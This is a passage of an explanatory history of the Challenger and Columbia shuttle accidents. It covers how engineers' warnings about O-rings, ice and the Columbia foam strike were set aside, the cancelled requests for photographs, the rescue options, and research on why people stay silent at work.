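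However, Thiokol had warned in February 1985 that cold made blow-by more likely, and Thompson's tests followed within weeks. The engineers had not found the temperature effect by searching old data for a pattern. Of the next eight flights, all at 67°F (19°C) or warmer, only one had field-joint damage. The ninth, 61-C, launched at 58°F (14°C) and had an eroded field joint. These results fit the warning, though a single cold flight is a weak test.

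Investigators later identified ice in the joints as another danger, which the engineers had not raised in their argument about stiff rubber and thick grease. About seven inches of rain had fallen on Challenger while it stood on the pad, almost three times the normal amount. When workers took apart the joints of an earlier shuttle, STS-9, water had poured out. According to a U.S. House of Representatives report, tests after the accident confirmed that water in Challenger's failed joint would have frozen and that the ice could have pushed the secondary ring out of its sealing position. If that happened, the backup the managers were relying on was out of place before ignition. No analysis of the earlier flights would have predicted this, because none had launched with its joints below freezing, but the engineers' recommendation to stay within the range of past flights would have avoided it.

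## Why did the foam strike on Columbia lead to no inspection?

Columbia's engineers asked only for photographs of the left wing, which the armed forces might have been able to take while the shuttle was in orbit. This was a smaller request than that of Thiokol's engineers, who had wanted to stop a launch. Three requests for photographs reached NASA managers within five days of Columbia's launch, and the armed forces began to prepare, but NASA told them to stop. *Decision-making during the flight*, a section of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, reconstructs the sixteen-day mission from logs, e-mails, interviews and recordings of meetings.

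### The strike on film

Columbia lifted off on the morning of Thursday 16 January 2003. The Intercenter Photo Working Group, the NASA engineers who check launch pictures, missed the foam strike when they first reviewed the video. At 9:30 the next morning, members at Marshall noticed something large hit the left wing, and within an hour those at Kennedy found the strike on sharper film.

None of the launch pictures showed what the foam had done to the wing. Of the five camera sites that could track a shuttle as it climbed, two did not capture the strike, a third lost track of Columbia, a fourth was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and the fifth showed only the top of the wing. Since no fragments passed over the top, the group reviewing the pictures concluded that the foam had hit below the leading edge. Its members had never seen such a large piece strike an orbiter so late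 in the climb. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle programme manager at Kennedy, to get pictures of the wing in orbit. Hale had a Top Secret clearance and knew how to ask for military help.

Senior managers were less worried. That afternoon Ralph Roe, who ran the programme's orbiter office, met Bill Reeves of United Space Alliance. Reeves then reported that the contractors would not work on the problem over the holiday weekend, although nobody had yet begun to analyse the strike. The reasons recorded in the log included the toughness of the carbon panels and a belief that the orbiter could safely re-enter once even after an impact that went right through its protection.

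### A team without an owner

United Space Alliance classed the strike as "out-of-family", and the rules required a team to examine any such event. That team became the Debris Assessment Team, with members from NASA, United Space Alliance and Boeing. Its chairs were Pam Madera, an engineering manager at United Space Alliance, and Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the orbiter's heat protection.

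The team's standing was unclear from the start. NASA did not designate it a "tiger team", the agency's term for a group appointed to solve a problem, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that no mission manager seemed to take responsibility for its work. The team reported to the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support during flights. That office's chief manager, Don McCormack, briefed the Mission Management Team. The managers asked for results by 24 January but gave the team no other direction.

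Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend. They estimated that the foam measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches, and calculated that it had hit the wing at about 750 feet per second (511 miles per hour), at an angle of less than 20 degrees. The investigators later found these estimates remarkably accurate, but the damage was much harder to estimate.

### What Crater could calculate

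Boeing had a mathematical model called Crater that used the size, speed and angle of a piece of debris to predict how deep it would dig into the orbiter's tiles. Engineers had calibrated the model against tests with small pieces of foam, ice and metal. NASA normally used it to check whether small debris, usually ice from the external tank, threatened the orbiter during launch. Nobody had used it before to assess a shuttle already in orbit.

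The test pieces were about three cubic inches. Boeing's larger estimate for the foam was 20 × 16 × 6 = 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as much. The board later put the true size at about 400 times that of the test pieces. At the same speed, foam 400 times larger carries 400 times the energy, and no test had shown whether the formula held at anything like that scale.

Crater predicted that the foam would dig deeper than the tiles were thick. If that was right, the heat of re-entry could have reached the aluminium underneath and burned through it. The engineers discounted the result for two reasons:

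- In the calibration tests, Crater had predicted more damage than the debris actually caused, so engineers regarded it as a "conservative" tool.
- The formula ignored the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the fragile outer part.

The formula did omit the dense layer, but nobody had shown by theory or experiment that this layer would stop a piece of foam this big. The argument that the formula was conservative was weaker, because a formula that overestimates the damage from a small pellet might easily underestimate the damage from something hundreds of times larger.

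The team had even less evidence about the carbon panels on the leading edge. It used a similar formula, calibrated with ice in 1984, which predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at angles above 15 degrees. A separate analysis of the foam's possible paths included one that hit the panels at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team used its judgement to raise the limit to 21 degrees, which only just covered the predicted angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analysed the panels further. Twelve of the other paths led to tiles, and the team concentrated on those.

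The Boeing engineer who ran Crater was formally trained on the program but had used it only twice before. He had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. Until then, more experienced engineers at Boeing's site in Huntington Beach, California, had done or overseen every Crater analysis. Boeing was moving the work to Houston, and Columbia's flight was the first that the Houston engineers handled without guidance from Huntington Beach.

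According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the shuttle programme predicted in October 2002 that the move would make missions more dangerous until the end of 2003, because few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate. Even so, neither the engineers in Houston nor the programme's managers asked anyone at Huntington Beach to help interpret Crater's results.

The team therefore had a prediction of severe damage and several untested reasons for not believing it. The risk depended on where the foam had hit, since some places, such as the seals around the landing gear doors, were much more vulnerable than others. Pictures could have shown where it hit, and might also have corrected the team's mistake of looking mainly at the tiles.

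### Three requests

On Sunday 19 January, Rocha e-mailed a manager in Johnson's engineering directorate to ask whether anyone had planned for the crew to inspect the wing. He never received an answer. On Monday, a public holiday, the team met informally and agreed that it needed pictures from outside NASA.

The Mission Management Team first discussed the strike on Tuesday morning. The programme's rules called for daily meetings during a flight, but the team had not met since Friday and met only five times during Columbia's mission. Linda Ham, who chaired it, asked how NASA had justified continuing to fly after earlier foam losses. She then said the strike hardly mattered for the current mission, because "there is not much we can do about it". The board thought her attention had already moved to the next mission, which NASA would have to delay if the case for flying with foam loss proved unsound.

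That afternoon the Debris Assessment Team held its first formal meeting. After two hours, every member supported asking for pictures, and Rocha agreed to make the request. He e-mailed Paul Shack, who managed shuttle engineering at Johnson, that without better pictures the answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". He asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

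| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, for the photo group | Wayne Hale at Kennedy | Hale called a military representative on 22 January |
| 21 January | Bob White, a United Space Alliance manager whose staff were on the Debris Assessment Team | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration at Johnson | Austin called a Defense Department office the same day |
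| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, for the Debris Assessment Team | Paul Shack at Johnson | Shack told Rocha the next day that the orbiter office was not asking for pictures |

None of these requests followed the normal route during a mission, which went from the Mission Evaluation Room to the Mission Management Team and then to the flight dynamics officer in Mission Control, who would make the official request. Rocha's team went through the engineering directorate largely because managers from the first two groups had taken so little part in the team's work. The choice was understandable, but it made the request look useful to engineers rather than necessary for the mission.

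### Ninety minutes on 22 January

Austin had told the Defense Department that he was only gathering information, but an officer there took the call as a request and began working on it. On Wednesday morning Hale called a military representative at Kennedy, who contacted U.S. Strategic Command, where planners started to identify equipment that could photograph Columbia. Hale also asked Phil Engelauf, who represented Mission Control on the Mission Management Team, to have the flight dynamics officer make an official request, and Engelauf started to arrange it. Hale had done all this without Ham's authorisation.

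Austin then told Ham about the calls. The board believes that she asked him who wanted the pictures, and that he described his conversation with White and the concerns of White's employees. Ham also asked Roe and Engelauf, as well as a senior manager at United Space Alliance and the Mission Evaluation Room manager on duty, whether there was a "requirement" for pictures. They all said they had not requested any and knew of no official request. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the strike.

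NASA cancelled the request at 8:30 a.m., within 90 minutes of making it. The liaison officer told Strategic Command that NASA had found resources of its own. The cancellation stopped the work that Page's and White's requests had started, and it effectively ended Rocha's request too.

According to personal notes that the board obtained, Ham said that NASA had dropped the matter "since even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it." She was also concerned that turning the orbiter to face the cameras would interrupt the science experiments. She and other managers thought the pictures would be too coarse to show a small area of damage. However, nobody in the mission's chain of command had the clearance to know what the military's equipment could do, and the board found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out how good the pictures would be.

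About an hour after the cancellation, Ham e-mailed Austin and Roe to ask whether foam was too light ever to cause dangerous damage. Roe doubted that they could make such a general statement. Austin answered "NO" and explained that foam could damage the orbiter badly enough for part of its structure to fail during re-entry. He listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas. The managers had this warning by that afternoon, but nobody reopened the question of taking pictures.

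An e-mail to Roe from Calvin Schomburg, an engineer whom the managers regarded as an expert on the tiles, helps explain why there was no inspection. Schomburg wrote that there were perhaps 200 to 400 places among the 23,000 tiles on the orbiter's underside where a big enough hit could lead to the loss of the crew. But earlier strikes by pieces of similar size had left gouges only 8 to 10 inches long, and he expected nothing worse this time. The managers repeatedly asked for his opinion and did not seek anyone else's. He was not an expert on the carbon panels, and neither he nor the managers distinguished carefully between the panels and the tiles.

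### A need that engineers could not prove

A United Space Alliance manager told Madera that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need." She put the question on the agenda for the team's second meeting, that Wednesday afternoon. When investigators later asked members what the phrase meant, most shrugged. They thought the need was obvious because they could not reliably predict the damage without seeing it, but they knew of no rule that made pictures mandatory.

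To get pictures, the team had to show that the strike threatened the crew. To show that, it needed to know where the foam had hit and how badly it had damaged the wing, which it could learn only from pictures. The team's analysis was too uncertain to show that Columbia was in danger, and managers took the lack of proof as a reason not to look. But pictures are most useful when the analysis is inconclusive, because engineers who can already prove that a wing has a hole in it have little need for them.

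The board concluded that NASA had reversed the burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe. Lund had described a similar reversal at Thiokol, but the engineers there began the evening with the power to block the launch. The Debris Assessment Team had no such power, and if it failed to persuade managers, Columbia would return on schedule without an inspection.

Some members of the team had also heard that the programme was not seeking pictures, and the team mistook this for the final answer to its request. The managers had been reacting largely to Hale's calls, and Ham had not considered the team's arguments. Nobody explained this to the engineers, so they had no way of knowing that they could ask again.

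After the meeting, Rocha read Shack's message that the orbiter office did not want outside help. He wrote a reply calling this the "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible) answer". He warned that severe damage in the worst place could "present potentially grave hazards", and that without pictures the engineers would certainly not reach a confident conclusion. He quoted NASA's safety posters, "If it's not safe, say so", and added, "Yes, it's that serious."

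Rocha printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told the board that he did not want to jump the chain of command. He had already raised the matter with Shack, and he would defer to management's judgement.

Rocha had another chance to get images the next day, when Barbara Conte of Mission Control's directorate called to explain what kinds of pictures might be available. She offered to pursue a request through her own channels. Rocha declined because he thought that the programme's managers would still have to approve it and that the team could not change their minds without firm data. Conte raised his concern anyway with Leroy Cain, the flight director responsible for re-entry. After checking with Engelauf, Cain wrote that the programme had said no and he considered it "a dead issue".

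Rocha's team met again that afternoon and discussed adding a slide about the pictures to its presentation for managers. Many members still thought the request for them was valid, but the team eventually dropped the idea of a slide. When Boeing's analysts asked Schomburg why they were working so hard if managers already believed the damage was minor, he replied that the analysts were new and would learn from the exercise.

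### From forty minutes to three

At 7 a.m. on Friday 24 January, the contractors presented the team's findings to McCormack. So many engineers came that some stood along the hallway. The presenters described five possible cases of damage and said a sixth was unfinished. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that the team had used Crater far outside its test data. Even so, they concluded that their analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue.

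The briefing took 40 minutes, even after the engineers had cut it considerably to fit the schedule. An hour later, the Mission Management Team spent three minutes on it. McCormack gave the summary from memory or notes, without the engineers' charts. Engelauf had already told the meeting that the crew knew about the strike and that there were "no concerns".

McCormack said that the foam might have caused significant tile damage and that there was "a lot of uncertainty in all this", but that the thermal analysis did not indicate a burn-through. Ham asked him to confirm that this meant no catastrophic damage, only tiles to replace. McCormack agreed, saying that they did not see a safety-of-flight issue "yet in anything that we've looked at." Ham then summarized this as "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission", without the "yet" or the limit to what the engineers had examined.

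McCormack added that he saw no problem if the foam had hit the carbon panels. He did not explain that he had extrapolated this conclusion from ice tests, and nobody asked. Schomburg then spoke from the back of the room, where people listening by telephone could not hear him. Ham told them that Schomburg did not expect a burn-through either, asked if there were any questions, and the meeting moved on. The official minutes, which she signed, do not mention the foam strike.

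The simplest explanation for the managers' confidence is that their engineers had told them there was no safety issue. SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference with Linda Hamm, Phil Engelauf* (2003) records Engelauf saying of the foam, "I think we got the wrong answer on the analysis." That is true, but it omits how fragile the answer was. A manager could have discovered this in a few minutes by asking how Crater worked or what the result would be if the foam had struck a panel.

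### The last week in orbit

Rocha came to accept the conclusion. On Sunday 26 January he discussed the remaining case, a strike near the landing gear door, with two Boeing analysts who were confident in their results. He e-mailed his managers that this case raised no safety-of-flight issue either. He also complained that Friday's meeting had left Ham with the impression that all the work was finished. McCormack corrected that impression at the next meeting, on 27 January, and reported the final conclusion.

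The same day, a structural engineering manager at Johnson asked Rocha and several others whether they agreed that there was no safety issue, and they all said yes. Most of the structural engineers at Johnson still wanted pictures, but had given up trying to show that they were mandatory. They questioned whether anyone knew enough to say that the vehicle was safe, but unlike the engineers at Thiokol, they never formally told their managers that it was unsafe.

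Others kept working on the problem unofficially. Carlisle Campbell, a landing gear engineer at Johnson, and Bob Daugherty, a colleague at NASA's Langley Research Center, feared that heat might burst the tyres. They arranged simulations of a landing with two flat tyres, which were run after hours because astronauts were using the simulator and nobody had formally requested the work. On 28 January, Daugherty asked Campbell whether people were "just relegated to crossing their fingers and hoping for the best". Their concerns never reached the Mission Management Team.

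NASA's safety officials did not press for pictures either. On 22 January, Michael Card of the headquarters safety office raised the subject with a safety manager at Johnson and with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety. The Johnson manager had heard that the strike was "in-family", and O'Connor deferred to the shuttle programme. A week later, Card discussed an offer of military help with William Readdy, the head of space flight at headquarters. Because the Mission Management Team had found no safety issue, Readdy would accept the offer only if taking the pictures did not interfere with other work, and none were taken. The board counted eight such missed opportunities, in addition to the three requests.

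The crew learned of the strike on 23 January, when flight director Steve Stich e-mailed the commander and pilot so that a reporter's question at a press conference would not surprise them. He told them that the strike was otherwise "not even worth mentioning" and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". Columbia began its re-entry on 1 February as planned.

### Ham's account

According to SpaceRef, Ham told reporters on 22 July 2003 that nobody had raised a request for pictures at Mission Management Team meetings, so the team had never refused one. She said she had heard by telephone of a possible request and spent much of that Wednesday trying to find out who wanted the pictures and what they wanted to see. She could not find anyone, so she did not pursue it. She also said she was not reluctant to ask for outside help.

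Ham learned only weeks after the accident that the request had come from Rocha and Madera. She said Madera had attended the Mission Management Team and Rocha had listened from downstairs, but neither had mentioned pictures. When asked how much responsibility she bore, she told reporters that she was accountable as the team's leader but had to rely on experts for the analysis, and said, "I don't believe anyone is at fault for this" (SpaceRef transcript, part 2).

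The record supports part of this account. The recordings contain no request for pictures, and the managers she called told her they knew of none. It was also reasonable for her to want to know what the pictures should show, because a photographer would need to know where to aim.

But the account does not explain why she stopped preparations that were already under way, when she could have let them continue while she looked for the engineers. Austin had told her about the calls and, if the board's reconstruction is right, had also pointed her towards the contractor's staff on the Debris Assessment Team. A call to Rocha or Madera would have answered her question, but she asked managers whether they had a requirement, and they did not need the pictures for their work.

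Ham also explained her remark that there was not much NASA could do. She said she had been thinking aloud, partly about the shuttle's lack of a kit for repairing tiles or carbon panels. She was right that it had no kit, but nobody had yet considered what the crew or another shuttle could do without one.

### Could NASA have saved the crew?

After the accident, several NASA officials told the board that nothing could have saved the crew even if they had known about the damage. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the board asked NASA on 2 May 2003 to work out what it could have done, and that the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told a Senate hearing it was "inconceivable" that the answer would be nothing.

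NASA's *STS-107 In-Flight Options Assessment* (2003) examined whether Columbia's crew could have repaired the damage or the shuttle Atlantis could have rescued them. The accident investigation board told NASA's engineers to make the generous assumptions that NASA discovered the damage early and recognised it as catastrophic, and that it was willing to launch Atlantis with the same kind of foam ramp that had damaged Columbia.

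The time available depended on lithium hydroxide, the chemical that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin air. Columbia had 69 canisters, which would have lasted until the morning of 15 February, thirty days after launch, if the astronauts had stopped their experiments, avoided exercise and slept twelve hours a day. Oxygen would have lasted about a day longer, even with the spacewalks needed for a rescue, and there was enough food and water. Columbia could not have reached the International Space Station, because changing its orbit would have taken nearly thirty times as much propellant as it had.

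| Date | NASA's rescue timetable | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | NASA learns of the strike | Page asks Hale for pictures |
| 18 January | NASA urgently requests military pictures | Boeing estimates the foam's size and speed |
| 19 January | Pictures prove inconclusive; NASA plans a spacewalk and alerts Kennedy | Rocha asks about an inspection and gets no answer |
| 20 January | Astronauts find the damage and begin saving supplies | Engineers agree informally that they need pictures |
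| 22 January | Last day to start preparing Atlantis | NASA cancels the request for pictures |
| 9–11 February | Atlantis has a launch opportunity each evening | Columbia has been lost since 1 February |
| 15 February | Columbia's lithium hydroxide runs out | |

Even without military pictures, the crew could probably have found the hole on a spacewalk. One astronaut, with towels taped to his boots to protect the wing, would have held on to the open cargo bay door and stretched across to the wing. A second would have climbed down the first one's body to look at the underside of the leading edge. NASA rated the risk of injury as low and the chance of a clear answer as high.

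A repair was much less promising. To fill a six-inch hole in a carbon panel, the astronauts would have pushed in a bag of metal scraps and bags of water, covered the opening with insulation, and turned the wing away from the sun until the water froze. This was meant only to delay the burn-through until the crew could bail out at around 30,000 feet. The thermal analysis was inconclusive and gave no indication that this would work. The repair might also have made the hole bigger.

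The rescue had better odds. Atlantis was already due to launch on 1 March, with its engines installed and its tank and boosters joined. Crews working around the clock could have had it ready by about 10 February. It would have carried four astronauts and flown within about 20 feet of Columbia for eight or nine hours. During that time, spacewalkers would have delivered fresh lithium hydroxide and brought Columbia's crew across in borrowed suits, two at a time at first. Eleven people would have returned in Atlantis, and Mission Control would have steered the empty Columbia into the Pacific.

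The board called a rescue "challenging but feasible", in the text published by Spaceflight Now, but almost everything had to go right. The launch pad work had to take 11 days, when the record was 14, and the rescue crew would have had two weeks to train instead of most of a year. NASA rated most individual steps as low or moderate risk but warned that the combined risk was higher. Managers would also have had to skip the Flight Readiness Review and launch four more astronauts with the foam problem unsolved. By a crude count, foam had fatally damaged one shuttle in 113 flights, so another fatal strike was unlikely. However, the rushed preparations would have added dangers that nobody could measure.

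Opinions differ on how realistic these options were. A Spaceflight Now report argued that neither had any real chance, because managers had no conclusive proof of a breach and would have had to launch another orbiter that might suffer the same damage. PBS's *Space Shuttle Rescue Scenarios* called the crew's chance of survival slim. The risk to Atlantis is a serious objection, but the lack of proof is a weaker one, since it resulted partly from the managers' decision not to look.

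The dates also limit how much the cancellation on 22 January can explain. If the military had photographed a clear hole that day, Kennedy Space Center would have had to start work on Atlantis almost immediately for a rescue to have any chance. If the pictures had been unclear, planning and carrying out a spacewalk would have taken another two days, while Columbia kept using its supplies at the normal rate. A rescue would have been more realistic if NASA had acted on Page's request of 17 January, but Hale did not call the military until five days later. Blurred pictures might also have reassured managers rather than persuaded them to order a spacewalk.

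The belief that nothing could be done was therefore wrong during the first few days of the flight and may have become nearly true by the time Ham ended the requests. Nobody knew this at the time because nobody had worked out how long the supplies would last or how quickly Atlantis could launch. NASA later said it had not considered a rescue because it did not know Columbia was fatally damaged, while Ham had reportedly said there was no point in looking for damage because NASA could not do anything about it. Together, these positions gave NASA no reason to investigate either the damage or the possible remedies.

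## What made the objections easy to set aside, and what did objecting cost?

By the night of the Challenger teleconference, Thiokol's engineers had been writing to their managers about the O-ring problem for six months. Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of 22 July 1985 that if the company did not find a solution soon, NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor or a flight might fail. He wrote again on 31 July to Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering.

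### The memos of 1985

The second memo was about flight 51-B, on which a nozzle joint had lost its primary ring. Boisjoly wrote that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, because the secondary ring could not keep up as the gap opened. He warned that the result could be "loss of human life". An unofficial team had been assigned to the seals twelve days earlier, but he called the team "essentially nonexistent" and asked for an official one with full-time members.

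Jack Kapp, Boisjoly's manager, countersigned the memo, and copies went to him and three other managers, Allan McDonald, Larry Sayer and Boyd Brinton. According to Boisjoly's *Pre-Disaster Background*, his boss also stamped it "company private", and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to the Rogers Commission in February 1986. Lund and the four men who received copies all took part in the January teleconference. The Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* list Kapp, Sayer and Brinton as silent that night. Thiokol's managers therefore knew how worried Boisjoly had been, but the NASA managers on the call had probably never seen the memo.

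In one sense the memo worked, because Boisjoly asked for a team and got one. The team first met officially on 15 August with five full-time members, and by the end of the month Thiokol had sent NASA 43 ideas for redesigning the field joint. But he had not asked Thiokol to stop flying in the meantime, so nobody had to decide whether flights should stop.

On 22 August, Arnold Thompson proposed a quicker fix, using thicker shims (the metal strips that tightened the joint) and a slightly fatter O-ring. In his example, the two changes together would nearly double the squeeze on the ring. The fatter ring also coped better with cold. Boisjoly reports that at 50°F (10°C) it lost contact with the metal for two or three seconds, about as long as the existing ring did at 75°F (24°C). The shuttle kept flying with the existing ring. Thompson told the Rogers Commission that the fatter ring did not suit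 the joints Thiokol assembled in its factory, and that some people feared a mix-up if the field joints used a different size.

By October the team was complaining about Thiokol itself. Robert Ebeling began a report to McDonald with "HELP!" and said the team was "constantly being delayed by every possible means". Three days later, Boisjoly wrote that a purchase request had to pass through six to eight people before anyone placed an order. The team had taken the problem to Joseph Kilminster, who told them to chase each task themselves. Boisjoly gave his report to his boss's secretary and never heard back. He also says Marshall told him not to mention the urgency of the problem when he asked some 130 experts for ideas at a conference that month.

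Ebeling went further than any of the memos, telling other team members that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When a commission member asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

### Rockwell's doubts about the ice

Rockwell, which built the orbiter, also had doubts about launching Challenger, but its concern was ice. Workers had left water running slowly overnight to keep the launch pad's pipes from freezing, a step NASA had never taken before. Wind and cold turned the water into thick ice on the launch tower, including on the route to the baskets the crew would use to escape a fire.

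Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division, was in California. His engineers considered three ways in which ice might damage the orbiter's tiles:

- It might fall from the tower and blow against the orbiter, though they calculated that it would travel only about halfway.
- It might lie on the launch platform and ricochet upwards when the engines lit.
- The boosters might suck it towards the vehicle as they ignited, since they draw in a great deal of air.

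They could not rule out the last two because nobody had launched in such conditions. At 8:45 a.m. Florida time, Petrone called his managers at Kennedy and told them to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was not safe to launch.

The Mission Management Team met fifteen minutes later. Robert Glaysher, one of Petrone's vice presidents, began by saying that Rockwell could not "100 percent assure" that it was safe to fly, and quickly changed this to "cannot assure". His colleague Martin Cioffoletti said they did not have enough data to be certain that nothing would hit the orbiter. But NASA's own engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter even in a stronger wind, and they did not expect it to rebound into the vehicle. Three senior NASA managers recommended going ahead.

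Arnold Aldrich, who led the meeting, remembered Glaysher declining to give an "unqualified go" because the ice posed "a small additional, but unquantifiable, risk". He also remembered that Glaysher had not asked him to stop. In the roughly 15 minutes between Petrone's call and the meeting, the wording had changed from "not safe" to "cannot assure", and Aldrich came away thinking the risk was small. It is impossible to tell how much of this came from Glaysher's phrasing and how much from Aldrich's memory.

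Horace Lamberth, NASA's director of shuttle engineering at Kennedy, said that Rockwell's position "just didn't come across" as its usual no-go. John Peller, Rockwell's vice president for engineering, had told a NASA counterpart that serious damage was unlikely but that he could not prove it would not happen. He later agreed that he had never said "no-go". But Cioffoletti believed Aldrich had understood that Rockwell did not favour launching. General Kutyna told Petrone that at the launch conferences he had attended, the answer had to be go or no-go, not "maybe".

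The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and did not accept that it was a recommendation against launch. NASA had asked everyone to contact Aldrich or Moore with any objection about the weather, and Rockwell made no further objection after the meeting. But the commission was not convinced that NASA's senior managers had given the concern proper weight. Although the ice played no part in the accident, the commission called the decision to launch through it questionable and said NASA seemed to want the contractor to prove the launch unsafe. It also thought someone should have told the crew that their escape route was icy.

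Both criticisms seem fair. Under the normal burden of proof, "cannot assure" should have been enough to hold the launch, and Glaysher and Cioffoletti may have thought they were saying no in the usual way. But by then NASA's managers were listening for an explicit "no-go", and they heard the words as a reservation.

### The last line of the slide

The Debris Assessment Team had a different difficulty in 2003 because it put its warning and its reassurance on the same slide. The slide, which it used to brief Don McCormack on 24 January, was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A reader would naturally take this to mean that the real damage was likely to be less severe than predicted. Only the last line showed that the foam was 1,920 cubic inches, while the test pieces were 3.

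The Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed this slide in its report with a critique by Edward Tufte, who had earlier criticised Thiokol's charts. He pointed out that "conservatism" in the title referred to the choice of test models, not to the predicted damage. He suggested the headline "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead. The slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings that ranged from a barely detectable effect to damage that would kill everyone aboard. In the line "it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity", "it" meant damage to the tiles, but the slide did not make this clear. The slide had eleven short sentences in six levels of headings and bullet points, with the most important fact at the bottom.

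The slide's title is the serious problem. Tufte also objected that the slide wrote cubic inches in three different ways, which is untidy but probably misled nobody. The board thought it easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that it dealt with a threat to the crew's lives. The board had also been surprised to receive slides from NASA officials instead of technical reports.

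A better slide would probably not have changed the decision. McCormack heard about the mismatch directly from the engineers, and he briefed the Mission Management Team without their charts. Tufte's headline would also have fit poorly with the engineers' own conclusion that their analysis showed no safety-of-flight issue. To write that headline honestly, they would have had to say that they did not know whether Columbia was safe. Saying so might have helped, though by then little time was left for a rescue.

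Tufte blamed the readers as well as the slide. Wald and Schwartz (2003), in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, quoted him as saying that senior managers had seen only a filtered version of a summary, but that a careful reader of the Boeing material would have found real doubts in it. The managers' "real fault", he said, was that they "didn't look beneath the optimistic surface". His criticism of the managers is easier to defend than the claim that a badly designed slide doomed the crew.

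### What would have made an objection harder to set aside?

The table compares the three objections by features that could have forced somebody to respond.

| Feature | Thiokol, 27 January 1986 | Rockwell, 28 January 1986 | Debris Assessment Team, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit recommendation | No launch below 53°F (12°C), later withdrawn | "Cannot assure" that it is safe | Asked for pictures, then reported no safety issue |
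| Person addressed | Marshall's managers, at Level III | Aldrich, at Level II | Shack, then McCormack |
| Written record | Faxed charts, then a signed fax reversing them | Spoken at the meeting | E-mails and slides; nothing in the official minutes |
| Route past the immediate manager | McDonald argued with Marshall directly | An invitation to call Aldrich or Moore | Conte's offer of help, which Rocha declined |
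| Poll that reached the engineers | A general question to everyone on the line | Aldrich asked the two vice presidents | A manager asked if they agreed there was no safety issue |

Thiokol's explicit recommendation against launching had more effect than the other objections. George Hardy would not go against it unless Thiokol withdrew it. Neither Rockwell nor the Debris Assessment Team gave NASA anything as definite. A definite recommendation is easier to attack, as when Mulloy questioned the 53-degree limit, but he still needed Thiokol to withdraw the recommendation. It was vulnerable because Thiokol's managers could withdraw it without the agreement of the engineers who had written it.

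It also mattered who heard the objection. Aldrich never heard a clear "no", because Thiokol's plain recommendation against launching stopped at Marshall and Rockwell, which did reach him, did not state its objection plainly. If Reinartz had relayed Thiokol's first recommendation, Aldrich would have known by nine o'clock that two major contractors were worried about the cold, for unrelated reasons. He might then have taken Rockwell's carefully worded objection more seriously.

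Written objections seem to help only when someone has to answer them. Boisjoly's memo went into the files, as Leon Ray's had at Marshall in the 1970s, and the shuttle kept flying. On the night of the teleconference, Hardy asked for Thiokol's final recommendation in writing, but nobody asked for the engineers' reasons for disagreeing with it. When William Lucas saw the faxed recommendation the next morning, he took it to mean that the temperature would not matter. If a page of dissent had been attached, he would at least have known that the argument was not over.

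A procedure for bypassing the immediate manager helps only if people use it and expect it to make a difference. Rockwell's managers could have telephoned Aldrich again before the launch. Rocha turned down Barbara Conte's offer because he expected it to lead back to the same managers, and he never sent his strongest e-mail. NASA later set up a formal procedure for dissent.

Polling the engineers would not have been enough. At Thiokol, the question came after the engineers had lost the argument. When a manager asked Columbia's structural engineers, they agreed that there was no safety issue, but they might have answered differently if asked whether they knew enough to call the shuttle safe. The Columbia board suggested that a manager could have said, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." That request would have exposed the gap in the analysis without anyone having to claim that the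 wing had a hole in it.

### Research on speaking up

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard Business School professor, has used Columbia for years to study why people stay quiet at work. In *Barriers and Facilitators of Teaming* (2017), she contrasted Rocha's account with that of Leroy Cain, the flight director. Rocha said he could not speak up because "I was too low down in the organization" and Linda Ham was far above him. Cain said that team members were "duty bound" to voice their concerns, which is hard to reconcile with his calling the request for pictures "a dead issue" during the mission.

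Edmondson doubts that an organisation should rely on courage or duty, and argues for *psychological safety*, the belief that one will not be punished or humiliated for raising ideas, questions, concerns or mistakes. There is some evidence that NASA lacked it. Joseph Grenny, a consultant who had worked with the agency's contractors, told Wald and Schwartz that they called it "NASA Chicken" when people waited for somebody else to raise a problem first. An unnamed NASA engineer told them that "the humiliation factor always runs high". These are only two people's impressions, but the Columbia board also found that members of the Mission Management Team felt pressure to keep quiet about anything outside their speciality.

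Uncertainty about the danger may also have kept people quiet. In *Facing Ambiguous Threats*, Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson (2006) treat the foam strike as an ambiguous threat, a sign that might or might not point to a catastrophe. They argue that people faced with such a sign tend to dismiss whatever contradicts their existing view. They compare NASA with hospitals where staff can call a rapid response team when a patient shows early signs of trouble. A nurse can call the team without first proving that the patient is dying, whereas Rocha's team had to show a "mandatory need" before it could get pictures.

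The words people used may have made the threat seem smaller. At a workshop that Miller describes in *Ambiguous Threats*, Edmondson observed that "foam" does not sound dangerous and that "shuttle" sounds like routine transport. This was her interpretation, and the workshop, a teaching exercise in which the audience played NASA staff, did not test it. Park and Tangirala (2025), in *Why Employees Stay Silent When They See Warning Signs of a Problem*, reported that employees speak up less about complex and unprecedented threats, partly because they are overloaded and partly because they rely on leaders to decide. Rocha's willingness to defer to management fits this finding.

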